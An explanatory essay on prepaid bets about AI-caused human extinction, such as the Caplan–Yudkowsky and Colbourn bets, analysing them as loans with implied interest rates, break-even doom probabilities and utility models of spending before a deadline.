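# Betting on AI Doom: Can a Bet on Human Extinction Be Rational for the Person Who Makes It?

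## What a bet on the end of the world looks like

A bet on doom is a wager between a pessimist, who thinks artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone by an agreed date, and an optimist, who thinks it won't. In this debate, doom means human extinction caused by AI, though bettors sometimes define it a little differently.

Some of the pessimists build the technology themselves. In *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?*, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September with a public warning. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

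People who make forecasts like these are often challenged to bet on them, since a wrong forecast costs the forecaster money only if they have bet on it. But the usual kind of bet gives a person who expects doom no reason to accept.

### Why an ordinary bet fails

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others made an ordinary bet about AI. They staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 that it would not. The agreed terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), put the odds at 4:1, so MacAskill's side would win four dollars for each dollar it staked.

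Whether such a bet is worth taking depends on its expected value, the average result when each outcome is weighted by its probability. Someone who gives explosive growth a 30% chance expects 0.3 × $240,000 in winnings and 0.7 × $60,000 in losses, for a net gain of $30,000. Someone who gives it a 5% chance would expect to lose $45,000 on that side of the bet, and so would prefer Moll's side. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%. Both sides can expect a profit because they disagree about the probability, and whoever turns out to be right can collect the winnings.

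In a bet on extinction with the same stakes as the growth bet, the pessimists pay $60,000 if people are still alive at the end of 2033. If everyone is dead, the optimists owe $240,000, but nobody is left to pay or receive it. A pessimist who puts the probability of doom at 30% therefore expects to lose 0.7 × $60,000, or $42,000, with no possible winnings to offset the loss. The expected loss falls to $600 at 99% and to zero at 100%, so no probability of doom gives the pessimist an expected gain.

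Better odds don't help the pessimist, because the winnings would come due only after extinction, when they are useless. For the same reason, an optimist can offer million-to-one odds against extinction without taking any risk. The offer is therefore no evidence that the optimist is confident, and a pessimist who declines it hasn't shown any doubt about their own prediction.

In *Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 forum post, a character named Alice thinks the world will end in a year. However sure she is, she has no incentive to bet on it in the ordinary way, because she couldn't collect her winnings if she were right. Reputation can't replace money as the incentive. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on a contest for forecasters of extinction risk, points out that you can't collect congratulations or a trophy after the end of the world either.

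### Paying the pessimist first

Changing the order of the payments solves the problem. Bob, the optimist, gives Alice, the pessimist, the money today, and she has a year to enjoy it. If the world ends, she has already had her winnings. If it doesn't, she returns the money with interest, plus a penalty for having been wrong. This is a prepaid bet, and it works because both people are alive whenever a payment is due.

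Two numbers describe most of what matters in such a deal. One is the repayment multiple, k, which is the amount repaid, adjusted for inflation, divided by the amount received. (If prices rise by 30% during the bet, a promise to repay $200 in today's money means repaying $260.) The other is the doom probability, d, which is the bettor's own probability that doom comes before the repayment date.

On the simplest count, the pessimist gains $1 for certain and pays back k dollars with probability 1 − d. The expected value is

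1 − k(1 − d),

which is positive when d is greater than 1 − 1/k. With k = 2 the pessimist needs a doom probability above 50%. With k = 4 it has to be above 75%.

Those thresholds are high. Suppose a person puts the chance of doom during the term of the bet at exactly 10%, which is enough to frighten most people. By this calculation, they shouldn't promise to repay more than about $1.11 for each dollar they receive. So someone can be sincerely alarmed about AI and still be right to refuse a bet that would make them repay twice what they received. But the calculation is crude, because it leaves out what a dollar could earn in the meantime and treats a dollar as equally useful to its owner whenever it comes.

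### From ounces of gold to "uninsurance"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, sketched a version of this design in 2007 while thinking about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out depending on events. A contract that pays only if the market no longer exists is hard to sell, so Yudkowsky suggested betting on the date by which the stakes would become worthless.

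In his example, the pessimist thinks gold will lose all its value in April 2020, and the optimist thinks this won't happen until 2030. The optimist pays the pessimist one ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and the pessimist pays back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. If the pessimist is right, he has received ten ounces while gold still had value, and the gold he owes is worthless. If the optimist is right, she has paid ten ounces and received twenty. If gold becomes worthless in 2025, they break even, each having paid ten ounces. The result depends on *when* the end comes, whereas later bettors used a single cut-off date.

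Yudkowsky imagined a market built from such contracts. It could not have distinguished between kinds of apocalypse, because gold might lose its value after AI had killed everyone or after a benevolent AI had made everyone rich. To tell these apart, he thought you could ask the participants why they were betting. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the market's prices would only reproduce interest rates. Yudkowsky argued back and conceded the point only later, writing in a comment under *Betting on bad futures* that he should just have said "Oops". Hanson's objection was to using the market as a source of forecasts, and it doesn't prevent two people who disagree from signing such a contract.

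Yudkowsky later made such bets himself. The forum LessWrong keeps a register of its members' bets, two of which are prepaid. In 2008 a user called Unknown paid him $10. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to making it friendly and the world doesn't end. Here k is 100, but the world's survival doesn't trigger repayment unless the AI is also built. In 2012 a user called MixedNuts paid him $100. Yudkowsky owes $200 in real terms in 2112 if life on Earth still involves disease, old age, work and natural birth, and most people haven't been uploaded into computers. Repaying double after a century amounts to real interest of about 0.7% a year, so those terms would appeal even to a pessimist with very little confidence in doom. The register shows neither bet as resolved.

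Also in 2012, Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, called the design an "uninsurance policy" in a post on the economics site Econlib. The pessimist takes a premium now, as an ordinary insurer does, but pays out if things turn out fine rather than if disaster strikes. The disasters Jones had in mind included a collapse in the value of American government debt and a war with machines.

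Jones also suggested prices. For $1 today, the pessimist might promise $2 in twelve years if they can put up collateral, which is property the optimist may seize if they don't pay. Without collateral, they might have to promise $4. These amounts represent annual returns of roughly 6% and 12%. The optimist, who is nearly sure of survival, can treat the deal as another investment, and what they charge beyond the normal return mostly covers the risk that the pessimist won't pay. Jones thought the main obstacle to such a bet was the pessimist's own trustworthiness. By the simple count above, a bettor whom nobody trusts needs a doom probability of 75%, compared with 50% for a trusted one.

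No one can firmly claim to have invented this kind of bet. The writer Gwern, commenting under Jones's post, guessed that it was the obvious answer to how to make money from an apocalypse, and possibly folklore among economists.

### The two Caplan bets

The best-known prepaid bet was made in January 2017 between the economist Bryan Caplan, the optimist, and Yudkowsky, the pessimist. Caplan regards the fear of AI extinction as fanciful and had, at the time, never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky suggested the bet half-jokingly, hoping Caplan's winning streak would help humanity survive.

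Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted by the US consumer price index, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 GMT. Nonaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with what people value. In this bet, k is 2 and the term is a little under thirteen years.

Caplan and Yudkowsky defined "ended" in detail. If biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, Caplan wins, whatever else has happened. Yudkowsky wins only if no such humans are left and an AI outside human control is diverting most of the resources that humanity could have used across the universe to things of little humane value. If someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, Caplan wins. If everything looks normal in 2030, it counts as normal, even if somebody argues that we live in a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving us. If Caplan dies,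 his heirs can claim the money. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, provided they inherited more than $200 from him.

Most of these details determine who was right but have little effect on who gets paid. If a virus killed every human in 2028 without any help from AI, Caplan would technically win but couldn't collect. He recognized this, and said he would happily have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. In practice, the payment depends on whether people are still alive in January 2030, except in a few strange cases where somebody, perhaps an uploaded mind, survives the end of the world and wants to settle the bet.

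For nine years, nobody else bet with Caplan on these terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second taker, Greg Colbourn. Colbourn had already made a similar bet about the end of 2027, which Grilo (2024) describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

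The new bet has the same multiple and deadline as Yudkowsky's, but its term is less than four years. Doubling your money after inflation takes a return of about 5.5% a year over thirteen years, but about 19% a year over four. Caplan therefore called the new bet a much better deal for himself. He added that believers in doom ought to like it better too, because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

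He is right about his own side, but his argument to the pessimists is weaker than it looks, because doom now has much less time to arrive. By the simple count, Yudkowsky needed to believe that doom within thirteen years was more than 50% likely, while Colbourn needs to believe the same of doom in under four. Fast progress in AI could justify that, but it has to raise the yearly danger a great deal just to keep the bet as attractive as it was.

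Both bets remain open in December 2026, with a little over three years to run. No early settlement or change of terms is publicly known.

The payments in the 2017 bet, in 2017 dollars and assuming that Yudkowsky pays what he owes, look like this:

| Outcome | Person | Before 1 January 2030 | After that date | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The world survives | Pessimist (Yudkowsky) | receives $100 | pays $200 | −$100 |
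| The world survives | Optimist (Caplan) | pays $100 | receives $200 | +$100 |
| Doom | Pessimist (Yudkowsky) | receives $100 | nothing | +$100 |
| Doom | Optimist (Caplan) | pays $100 | nothing | −$100 |

In the last column, this is an even-money bet of $100, like one two friends might make on a football match. But a football bettor collects after the match and can spend the winnings whenever they like, while the pessimist can benefit from the $100 only before the world ends. Caplan describes it as extra spending money for the "Last Days".

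How much good the money does depends on its marginal utility, the benefit that one more unit of money brings its owner in a given situation. An extra $100 means a lot to someone with $200 to last the month and very little to someone with $20,000. How much the pessimist loses by giving up $200 in 2030 likewise depends on their situation then. They may be richer or poorer than they are now, and living in a world they didn't expect to see. So we can't judge whether the pessimist was wise to sign just by adding up the dollars.

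## The prepaid bet as a loan

A prepaid bet moves money the same way a loan does. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of an optimist who pays $100 today and a pessimist who repays $200 in ten years. A bank that lent $100 for ten years at 7.18% interest, compounded annually and due at the end, would pay and receive the same sums on the same dates. If the world ended in the meantime, neither the bank nor the optimist would be repaid.

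Every prepaid bet therefore has an interest rate, even if the bettors never mention one. If the bet lasts T years, the yearly rate after inflation is

k^(1/T) − 1.

In Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan, k is 2 and T is about 13, which gives an annual interest rate of 5.5%. In 2017 dollars, Yudkowsky's debt grows to about $105 after one year, $131 after five and $170 after ten, and reaches $200 at the end.

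Colbourn's earlier bet, with Vasco Grilo, was much more expensive. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo sent €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Here k is again 2, but the term is only 3.67 years, so the rate is about 21% a year.

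Banks usually quote their rates without adjusting for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, Yudkowsky's terms match a bank loan at about 8.6%, and Colbourn's match one at about 24%.

Caplan saw his side of the 2017 bet as a loan. He called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than the doom Yudkowsky feared.

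The economist Scott Sumner went further in a comment under Caplan's announcement. He asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. He thought the bet was "really just a loan", and the only difference he could suggest was that two well-known intellectuals had put their predictions on record.

### The break-even probability

Whether a loan at 5.5% is a good deal depends on what money can earn elsewhere. The simple threshold for the pessimist, 1 − 1/k, leaves this out. The market growth factor, R, accounts for it. R is the amount that one unit of money, borrowed or invested at the market rate, grows to over the term of the bet, after inflation. At 5% a year for 13 years, R is about 1.89.

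Suppose the pessimist values all money equally, whenever it comes and however much they already have. They receive $1 now, and could turn it into R dollars by the repayment date. On that date they owe k dollars, but only if the world has survived, which they think has a probability of 1 − d. Their expected gain, measured in money on the repayment date, is

R − k(1 − d),

and this is positive when

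d > 1 − R/k.

If money earns nothing, R is 1 and the formula gives the simple threshold again.

The table shows the doom probability that each pessimist needs if the yearly market return after inflation is 5% or 2%. Grilo uses the 5% figure for global stocks, based on their average from 1900 to 2022. The 2% figure is a more cautious assumption.

| Bet | Yearly rate in the bet | Doom probability needed if the market returns 2% | Doom probability needed if it returns 5% |
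| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky with Caplan, 13 years | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Colbourn with Grilo, 3.67 years | 21% | 46% | 40% |

The threshold for Yudkowsky's bet depends heavily on the market return. At 5%, he would owe $189 by 2030 on an ordinary $100 loan, so he risks only about $11 extra by promising $200. At 2%, he would owe $129 on the ordinary loan, so he risks $71 extra. Colbourn's threshold changes much less because his debt has under four years to build up ordinary interest. At either rate, most of what he owes beyond the original €10,000 is a penalty for being wrong.

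To break even, the pessimist has to believe the yearly chance of doom roughly equals the bet's interest rate minus the market's return. For Yudkowsky, that is about 3.3% if the market returns 2%, and under 0.5% if it returns 5%. For Colbourn, it is about 16% and 13% at the same market returns.

If the market returns more than the bet's own interest rate, the threshold falls below zero, and even someone certain that the world will survive should take the money. Colbourn thought he might be in this position, because he expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double over the term if the world survived. But Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticized the bet in the comments under Grilo's post, pointed out that anyone who accepts for this reason is betting on high returns to capital, "not really on doom".

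The formula also generously counts R dollars as a benefit to the pessimist even if the world ends, which assumes they have spent the money and everything it earned by then. If the money is still in an account when the world ends, it has done them no good, and the probability of doom can then have no effect on the decision.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal follows from the bet's likeness to a loan. An interest rate is the price of having something on one date instead of another. It depends partly on whether people expect ever to have to repay, and partly on when they want to have things. Hanson argued that these two influences would be very hard to separate in the prices of apocalypse bets.

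Two people could accept Yudkowsky's terms of 5.5% over 13 years, when the market returns 2%, for different reasons. One doesn't need the money but thinks doom is 40% likely. The other is sure the world will survive but needs a new roof now and can't borrow at a lower rate elsewhere. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell whether someone accepted it out of fear of AI or a need for cash.

A high real interest rate could come from fear of AI or from great hopes for it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain that people who expect humanity to go extinct next year have no reason to save, which leaves less money for lending and pushes rates up. People who expect economic growth to make them very rich next year also have little reason to save.

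Yudkowsky defended his market by saying that it could attract traders who were actually thinking about superintelligent AI, and that it would be interesting to see whether they arrived at a different interest rate. Hanson answered that existing markets already reveal short-term rates. He would have liked a market that revealed very long-term rates more explicitly, but he saw no way to make its traders think about a particular topic rather than whatever mattered most to the price.

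When Yudkowsky conceded the point under *Betting on bad futures*, he had reread the exchange and found the objection "a bit knockdown".

Yudkowsky has stated his opinion of AI openly, so nobody has to infer it from the interest rate in his bet with Caplan. But the objection weakens the idea that signing such a contract proves the opinion. If the market returns 5%, a person who thinks doom by 2030 is only 7% likely could accept Caplan's terms and expect to profit.

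Yudkowsky also preferred an open bet to a loan because he was uncomfortable borrowing from a banker if he privately expected never to repay, and he wanted both sides to understand the reason for the deal. One reader objected that a bank that expected prices to fall, which would make a fixed debt harder to repay, would hardly warn a customer signing a 30-year mortgage. In the reader's view, a borrower with no secret information just has a different opinion about the future and needn't announce it. That seems right, as long as the borrower intends to repay if the world survives.

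### Borrowing from a bank instead

If it is fair to borrow from a bank, a pessimist may not need to bet with an optimist, because a bank loan also goes unpaid after doom and banks compete for customers.

Within hours of Jones's "uninsurance" post on Econlib, one reader wrote that the pessimist didn't need insurance, only debt with a long enough term. Gwern agreed that long-term debt was probably the better choice, since the debt markets are so big. He added that a homeowner who takes out a mortgage can spend the money and go on living in the house. Another reader, who found it odd that survivalists weren't deep in debt, suggested a very large balloon mortgage on remote rural land. With a balloon mortgage, the borrower typically pays only interest until the end of the term, when the whole original sum is due. If society had collapsed by then, the borrower would have the land and nobody would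 be asking for payment.

A balloon loan that also defers the interest would work exactly like a prepaid bet. But a lender who receives nothing until the end takes a large risk on one borrower, so most balloon loans are mortgages on land. According to iter.ca, fewer banks have offered balloon loans since the 2008 financial crisis, although some smaller institutions still do.

Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet by his own standards. Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI, and paid back about 15,000 in four years, even at a high interest rate. Under the bet he owes 20,000 plus inflation. PauseAI gets the same amount either way, and after doom neither debt matters. If the world survives, the loan is at least 5,000 cheaper. This holds however likely Colbourn thinks doom is, so his pessimism can't justify choosing the bet over such a loan.

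The argument works perfectly only if the whole repayment comes at the end. Most personal loans require monthly instalments, which a pessimist should dislike because they could have used that money before doom. On a four-year loan of €10,000 at 10%, leaving inflation aside, the borrower pays about €254 a month, or €12,200 altogether. If doom comes after two years, they have paid back about €6,100, while a bettor has paid nothing.

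We can compare the two by counting every euro the same and assuming that the danger is constant over the four years:

| Chance of doom within four years | Expected repayments on the instalment loan | Expected repayment on a bet with k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | €8,700 | €10,000 |
| 60% | €7,900 | €8,000 |
| 90% | €4,600 | €2,000 |

At a 50% probability of doom, the loan is still cheaper than the bet. At 60% they cost almost the same, and at 90% the bet costs less than half as much. So a person who is nearly certain of doom, and whose bank offers only instalment loans, has a sound reason to prefer a bet whose interest rate looks terrible.

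Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. A lender had once refused him a mortgage on his property because it looked at his income and ignored his assets. He could borrow only against cryptocurrency, through services such as Aave, which runs on a blockchain without a bank. He was paying about 10% interest on one such loan, and saw no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15% over five years. He also worried about losing the cryptocurrency he had put up.

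This is a good answer to the suggestion of a bank loan, but the interest rates don't support his view that the credit available to him might not be much cheaper than the bet. At 10%, a debt of €10,000 grows to about €14,200 in 3.67 years. Even at 15%, it reaches €16,700, well short of what he promised Grilo. His stronger argument is that a loan would put his collateral at risk, whereas the bet didn't require any.

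Stein-Perlman also suggested that someone with $20,000 in shares could sell them all, keep $10,000 in cash, and use the other $10,000 plus borrowed money to buy $20,000 of shares again. They would own as many shares as before and have $10,000 to spend. Colbourn objected that the borrowing fees could be high, and that if the shares lost half their value, the lender could demand more money at once. A fall like that could ruin the plan years before anyone knew whether the world would survive, whereas Colbourn's bet with Grilo has only one payment date.

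Grilo didn't think cheaper loans were a reason to refuse a bet. He argued that if a bet is better than nothing and a bank loan is better still, the pessimist should keep borrowing from banks until the next loan would be as expensive as the bet, and then do both. This is right for someone who wants as much money as possible now, because banks lend only so much to one customer and a bet can supply money beyond that limit. Someone who wants just €10,000 and can borrow it more cheaply from a bank doesn't need the bet.

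An optimist could offer better terms to compete with the bank. Grilo calculated that he needed to get back about 1.2 times his money, after inflation, to do as well as he would in the stock market. Allowing for the chance of not being paid, he expected to receive only 90% of what Colbourn owed, so he could have accepted any multiple above about 1.33. But Stein-Perlman's hypothetical loan, at 15,000 for 10,000 over four years, also costs about 1.33 after inflation if prices rise by 3% a year. A pessimist who could get that loan would have no financial reason to promise Grilo more than the minimum he had reason to accept.

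## Spending the money or keeping it

Money that a pessimist receives before doom, whether from a bank or an optimist, does them no good until they use it. Zach Stein-Perlman based his main objection on this in the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He claimed that a bet on doom "can't possibly be good for you" unless you plan to spend all your money before the repayment falls due, or are really betting on high returns to capital. He thought people should look at consumption, which is what a person spends on living, instead of bankroll, which is the money a person holds and could still spend or stake.

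Suppose two pessimists each receive $10,000 in 2027 and promise to repay $20,000 in 2030. One puts the money in a savings account, and the other spends it on a long trip with her children. If the world ends in 2029, the saver will have had more money than the traveller but got no benefit from it. If the world survives, he has to repay the $10,000 he saved plus another $10,000. The bet can therefore only hurt him, while the traveller at least gets the trip in both cases.

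*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a forum post about investors who expect AI to transform the world soon, applies the same reasoning to large fortunes. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what traders know.) A bet on AI arriving soon ties up an investor's capital until the capital is worthless, so an investor who believes in that future would do better to spend more now.

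### Alice's vacation home

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that people who expect extinction will want to save less and borrow more. One reader doubted this and explained why with a hypothetical deal. Alice and Bob agree that there is a 50% chance the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob gives Alice $1 million today. If the world is still here the day after tomorrow, Alice gives Bob her $1.5 million vacation home.

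You can count every payment, weighted by its probability. Alice receives $1 million for certain and gives up $1.5 million half the time:

$1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,500,000 = +$250,000.

Or you can count what Alice has when it's all over. If the Earth explodes, she and everyone she loves are dead whether or not she took the deal, so it has gained her nothing. If it doesn't explode, she is $500,000 poorer:

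0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × (−$500,000) = −$250,000.

Both calculations use the same probabilities and prices. Their answers differ by $500,000 because the first counts the $1 million as a benefit even if the Earth explodes, while the second gives it no value in that case.

The right answer depends on what Alice can do with the money in a day. If everything she buys is worth its price to her, she has to spend at least $500,000 before the explosion to break even. The reader imagined her throwing a "mega-party" and doubted that this could be worth so much to her. Most people would waste a lot of the money if they had to spend half a million dollars in one day.

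Alice also owns a $1.5 million vacation home, so she probably has some savings. If she isn't already emptying her bank account today, adding another million won't change how she spends the day. The example therefore works only if Alice can use Bob's money before the explosion to buy something she couldn't have afforded without it.

### A model with two dates

Economists have a standard way to put this into mathematics. Divide a person's life into the time before the repayment date and the time after it. Call their consumption before that date c0, and their consumption afterwards, if the world survives, c1. A function u gives the benefit they get from each level of consumption. The person tries to make this sum as large as possible:

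u(c0) + (1 − d)u(c1).

The second term is multiplied by 1 − d because they enjoy c1 only if doom hasn't come. Money left over at doom adds nothing to the sum, which is Stein-Perlman's point about the bankroll.

Now add a very small bet. For each dollar, the pessimist can consume $1 more before the deadline and must consume k dollars less afterwards if the world survives. If u′ stands for marginal utility, the bet makes the pessimist better off when

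u′(c0) > k(1 − d)u′(c1).

The left side is the good an extra dollar does now, and the right side is the harm of giving up k dollars later, multiplied by the chance of having to do so.

A common assumption is that benefit rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that a dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. The condition for a small bet then becomes

k < (c1/c0) / (1 − d).

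For someone who consumes the same amount before and after the deadline, c1/c0 is 1 and the limit on k is 1/(1 − d). This is the simple threshold again, but it now applies only to someone who consumes the whole payment and has no other way to bring spending forward.

### Why savers have no use for the bet

Most people with savings can instead spend some of that money now, which costs them nothing if the world ends. If the world survives, each dollar they spent leaves them R dollars poorer, where R is the market growth factor. Borrowing at the market rate has the same effect.

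Someone who can do either will already have moved spending forward until moving another dollar would bring no benefit. At that point,

u′(c0) = R(1 − d)u′(c1).

Put this into the condition for a small bet, and it becomes

R(1 − d)u′(c1) > k(1 − d)u′(c1).

The other terms cancel, leaving k < R. So a person who can already borrow or run down savings at R should bet only if the repayment multiple, k, is lower than R, whatever they think the chance of doom is.

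A person who becomes more afraid of doom should spend more now, but drawing on their own savings will cost them less than betting with an optimist. The probability of doom doesn't affect which source of money is cheaper, because both cost something only if the world survives.

Suppose a pessimist has $100,000 in savings and wants to spend an extra $10,000 before the deadline. The market growth factor is 1.2, the figure Grilo used for his own bet, and the optimist wants double the money back. For simplicity, the pessimist's wages cover their other living costs.

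| | Takes the bet | Uses own savings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra spending before the deadline | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Original savings left unspent if doom comes | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Savings after any repayment if the world survives | $100,000 | $108,000 |

The bettor's only advantage is to die with an extra $10,000 in the bank. If the world survives, the bettor is $8,000 worse off.

The real bets fail this test at ordinary market returns. Even at 5% a year, R was only about 1.89 for Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan and 1.2 for Colbourn's with Grilo, while k was 2 in both.

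The result also makes it hard for two people to agree on terms. An optimist who can earn R in the market won't accept a k below R, and a pessimist who can borrow or draw on savings at R won't accept a k above R. If both can use the same market at the same rate, they have nothing to gain financially from a prepaid bet, however much they disagree about doom. The pessimist can act on their belief without a betting partner, by saving less or borrowing more.

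Some investors seem to do this. A commenter under *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* said they knew many people who expected transformative AI soon, and that these people were more attracted than others to cheap 30-year mortgages. They were also buying shares in AI companies, so they weren't preparing for certain extinction. But under the model, a pessimist would choose a cheap mortgage before a bet that required repaying twice the money.

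### Who could gain from it

The bet can help someone who has no cheaper way to get money to spend now. They may have no savings and no bank willing to lend to them, or their wealth may be in a pension or a house that they can't easily turn into cash. An extra dollar today can be worth much more to them than R dollars in a survival world, so they may reasonably accept a k above R.

Their fear of doom then affects whether they should bet. Suppose someone with no savings earns $50,000 this year and will earn $50,000 next year if the world survives. The deadline falls between the two years, k is 2, and the person thinks doom is 60% likely. By the simple count, they expect to gain 20 cents per dollar received, so they should bet as much as they can.

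With logarithmic utility, the best bet is only about $3,570, because each further dollar buys something less important this year and repaying it cuts into something more important next year. The bet does this person as much good as an extra $370 of spending this year.

At a doom probability of 90%, the best bet rises to about $18,200 and is as valuable to the person as an extra $9,900 this year. But if the world survives, the person must repay about $36,400 and live on the remaining $13,600, so even a bet that makes sense in advance can lead to a very hard year.

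In these examples, the pessimist repays out of future wages. One commenter under Grilo's post thought this version made the most sense, since a pessimist who lives on investments would have to hold back the repayment money until the deadline, which would be odd if they were really trying to spend before the end. The drawback, the commenter noted, is that the optimist has to rely on wages the pessimist hasn't earned yet.

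So the pessimist with the best financial reason to bet has no savings but will earn a good income later. That person is also one of the least attractive betting partners for an optimist who wants to be sure of repayment.

### Locking up the repayment

An optimist who doesn't trust the pessimist to repay might ask them to set the whole repayment aside at the start. This would protect the optimist, but it would also remove the pessimist's reason to bet.

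Let W be the pessimist's wealth and X the payment they receive. They lock up kX and can spend whatever remains:

W + X − kX = W − (k − 1)X.

Since k is greater than 1, this is less than W. A pessimist with $100,000 who receives $10,000 and locks up $20,000 has $90,000 left to spend before doom, instead of the original $100,000. If the world survives, the locked $20,000 goes to the optimist, and the pessimist is still $10,000 down. The deal leaves the pessimist less to spend in both outcomes, so it is a loss at any probability of doom.

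Interest on the locked money helps a little. If the money grows at the market rate, the pessimist needs to lock up only kX/R. With R at 1.2, that is about $16,700 instead of $20,000, which leaves about $93,300 to spend. To have more than the original $100,000 to spend, they would need k to be below R, as the saver did.

Yudkowsky made this objection to Colbourn in an online exchange, and a reader agreed that betting brings no obvious financial gain if you "hard-lock" the money you would have to repay. Another commenter argued that Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, would do better to donate X directly than to lock up 2X, plus a safety margin, so that somebody else would donate X.

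Colbourn replied that he would get the safety margin back. He also planned to keep about half his money for more than five years, because he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of surviving that long.

Keeping some money back in case the world survives is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it leaves the pessimist with less to spend before doom. If the pessimist with $100,000 locks up $30,000 instead of $20,000, they have only $80,000 left to spend, and the extra $10,000 they set aside is no use to them if the world ends. Someone who wants to have a certain sum left if the world survives can spend more now by using their own money than by betting at a k above R.

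The bet can give the pessimist more to spend before doom if they can keep using whatever they pledged. A family that puts up its house as security, for example, can live there until the deadline and spend the payment in the meantime. However, a mortgage on the same house might supply the money at a lower cost.

### How much earlier spending is worth

The forum user lexande answered the vacation-home example with a calculation about a more ordinary life. In it, Alice has $5 million in savings and expected future income, which she plans to spend at $100,000 a year for 50 years. Then she learns the world has a 50% chance of being destroyed in five years. She can move money between years without paying or earning interest.

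With logarithmic utility, she should consume twice as much in each year before the deadline as in each year after it, because she has only half a chance of reaching the later years. She therefore chooses c0 = 2c1, and her budget is

5c0 + 45c1 = $5,000,000.

The solution is for Alice to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and then, if the world survives, about $91,000 a year for 45 years. You can also get the first figure by dividing the $5 million by Alice's life expectancy of 27.5 years (5 + 0.5 × 45).

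This big change in her spending does her little good. Her expected utility rises only as much as it would if she kept to her old plan and could spend about 3% more in every year she was alive. The benefit of almost doubling her spending for five years barely exceeds the harm of living on 9% less for up to 45 years afterwards.

Overreacting would be far worse for Alice than doing nothing. Lexande also tried a plan in which she spends $550,000 a year until the deadline and $50,000 a year after it. This is as bad for her as cutting every year's spending on the original plan by about 23%.

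One person commenting on Chow and colleagues had the same worry about spending everything when there was a 50% chance of catastrophe. They would be penniless for the rest of their life if nothing happened, and they weren't sure a second house would have brought them much happiness if the world did end. They most wanted to live a long life and see their grandchildren, which money couldn't buy early.

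The 3% gain depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. If every dollar did Alice the same amount of good, which is roughly the assumption behind the simple count, she should spend all $5 million before the deadline, and her gain would be 82%. If doubling her spending cut the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was, her best plan would be to spend about $136,000 a year before the deadline and $96,000 a year after it, for a gain of 1.4%.

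Alice's gain grows quickly when she is nearly sure of doom. The table is based on the same $5 million, 50 years and logarithmic utility as before. Each gain is shown as the increase in spending, in every year she is alive, that would be worth as much to her.

| Chance of doom | Best yearly spending before and after a deadline in 5 years | Gain if the deadline is in 1 year | Gain if it is in 5 years | Gain if it is in 10 years |
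| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $110,000, then $99,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 50% | $182,000, then $91,000 | 0.7% | 3% | 5% |
| 80% | $357,000, then $71,000 | 7% | 27% | 36% |
| 90% | $526,000, then $53,000 | 25% | 77% | 85% |
| 99% | $917,000, then $9,000 | 640% | 530% | 300% |

Lexande concluded that giving up steady consumption is worth it only if you are very confident that the end is very near. The table supports the need for confidence but gives less support to the need for nearness. For the same total chance of doom, the new plan is usually less valuable with a deadline next year than with one in ten years, because Alice has less time to enjoy the money. A nearer deadline increases the gain only when she is almost certain of doom.

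All these gains depend on Alice being able to bring money forward for free. If most of her $5 million is income she hasn't earned yet, she has to get the cash from someone else. Suppose she has no savings, earns $100,000 a year, and can raise cash only through a prepaid bet, which she can repay over the 45 years after the deadline. At a 50% chance of doom and k = 1.5, her gain falls from 3% to about 0.6%. At k = 2, the multiple that Yudkowsky and Colbourn both accepted, her gain is zero.

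With a 90% chance of doom, the bet at k = 2 would still be worth 35% to her. But to gain that much, she would have to find an optimist willing to give her about $950,000 with her future wages as security.

The ordinary advice about saving looks better than many pessimists would expect. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, the blogger jefftk (2024) addresses people who avoid retirement accounts because they think AI will make them either rich or dead before they are old. He argues that even if you are unusually hopeful or fearful about AI, the chance that you will want money in retirement is large enough to plan for. Lexande agrees in a comment, adding that the calculation is the same whether money stops mattering for good or bad reasons.

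*Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* advises readers in their thirties or younger that they will usually be better off spending a dollar today than after 2050. One reader objected that invested money could grow enormously by then, if it was still worth anything. In Alice's example, her money doesn't grow at all, so her best plan would change if survival brought high returns.

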